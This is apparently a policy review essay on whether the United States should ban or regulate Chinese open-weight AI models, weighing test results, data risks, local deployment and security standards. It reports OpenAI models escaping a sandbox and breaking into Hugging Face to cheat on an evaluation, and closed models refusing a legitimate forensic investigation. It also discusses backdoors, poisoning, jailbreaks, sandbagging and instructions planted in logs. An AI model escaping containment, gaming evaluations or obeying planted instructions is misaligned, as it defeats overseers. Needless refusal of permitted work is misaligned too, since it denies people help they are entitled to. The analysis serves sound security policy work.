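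Besides citing tests, Remler argues that the most significant risks come from China's political system. He points to a 2017 law that obliges organisations to support state intelligence work and 2023 rules that give authorities access to training data and model parameters. These are good reasons to assign a backdoor a higher prior probability than for a publisher under no such obligation. They show that Beijing could demand a backdoor, but they don't show that it has done so.

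He also sometimes relies too heavily on the test results. He urges policymakers to judge Chinese models' capabilities in absolute terms, yet repeats CAISI's purely relative finding from 2025 that DeepSeek's agents were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions. In an August 2026 article that CNAS (2026) also published, he called Chinese safeguards "consistently weak", although CAISI had found a month earlier that GLM-5.2 refused most hacking requests even when testers used jailbreaks.

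### The case for running the models locally

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then used GLM-5.2 to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, finishing in hours what would usually take days. It ran the model on its own hardware, so none of its sensitive data had to leave the company.

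Uren concludes that an outright ban on foreign open-weight models doesn't make sense, because they are cheap, capable and can run on the user's own machines. CAISI's results support his claim that they are capable. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 never refused to build exploits when the request looked like a technical job. That willingness is a concern because criminals could use it, but it also made the model useful to Hugging Face.

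The argument about data doesn't need an evaluation, since a model on a company's own servers sends nothing to its publisher. Even the House committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of data reaching the publisher. But the argument doesn't cover people who use a publisher's online service. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, notes that a request to DeepSeek's service could carry up to 100,000 words of a startup's code and documents.

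Running a model locally also doesn't change its weights. If a publisher had trained a model to overlook break-ins by one group of hackers, the model would still overlook them on a computer with no internet connection. Attack logs contain text that the attacker wrote, so an attacker could plant instructions in them for the agent reading them. GLM-5.2's resistance to publicly known attacks is reassuring, but less so against an attacker who prepares for that particular model.

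Limiting what the model may do is the strongest part of the case because it works even if the tests missed a problem. An agent that can only read logs and write a summary could mislead an investigator, but it couldn't steal passwords or delete files, and the investigator can check the summary against the logs. The case depends on companies keeping to such limits, which no evaluation of a model can establish. Companies have a reason to loosen them, because an agent that can act for itself saves more work.

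### Security standards for every model

Fedasiuk also opposes a ban, which he considers unenforceable because people can download the models from dozens of sites. He concedes that no certification can guarantee the absence of a backdoor. He wants to make poisoning a model harder and to hold somebody accountable when it succeeds. Among other things, he suggests that American cloud providers offer only models that meet minimum scores on safety tests such as CAISI's jailbreak benchmarks, which he expects would exclude many Chinese models.

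A limit on jailbreak success rates would exclude some American models too. If the limit had been 50% in Cisco's test of long conversations, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Microsoft's Phi-4 would have failed along with Qwen and DeepSeek, while Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air would have passed. That is fine if the goal is safer cloud services, but jailbreak scores wouldn't address poisoned models, which Fedasiuk lists as his first concern. He cites 352,000 suspicious files that the security company Protect AI found on Hugging Face as evidence that poisoning is already a practical problem. But those files are a malware problem and don't show that anyone has poisoned a model's training.

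Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes testing all models for risks involving cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control, and possibly making access to the American market depend on the results. The evaluations support this proposal better, at least for cyberattacks, because testers can measure dangerous abilities more reliably than hidden intentions. How much danger is acceptable is a political judgement. Enforcement would also face Fedasiuk's problem, since a model that fails could still be downloaded elsewhere.

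Some opponents of bans understate the evidence. According to Brookings' *Why Open Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership*, people who call for restrictions typically cite security threats "with little to no supporting evidence". That claim is fair for deliberate backdoors, since nobody has publicly shown one in a Chinese flagship model, but it is wrong for exploits and for hijacking, where Chinese models did badly in CAISI's 2025 tests. The Atlantic Council calls a categorical ban "imprudent and short-sighted" but accepts that debates about particular models' security and provenance are legitimate.

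### Chinese responses

Chinese industry experts told the Communist Party newspaper Global Times that the inquiry into DoorDash was politically driven and that such actions would raise costs for American companies and consumers (*US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI*, 2026). CAISI's own figures for V4 Pro partly support the claim about costs. But even a politically driven inquiry could be right that a model is insecure.

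Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, has described releasing weights as a way to win acceptance abroad. In an interview that Uren quotes, Li said openness is necessary for now if people are to use Z.ai's models. The open weights let CAISI test GLM-5.2 on its own servers and let Hugging Face run it privately, but Z.ai hasn't released the training data.

The Chinese government may also stop allowing some open-weight releases. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes an approach that would let publishers release basic models freely, require a security review for frontier models, and keep the most sensitive ones in China. Foreign companies could keep using the weights they already have. But testers could no longer scan the weights of the newest models or fine-tune them to expose sandbagging, and would have only the online access that publishers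 chose to sell.
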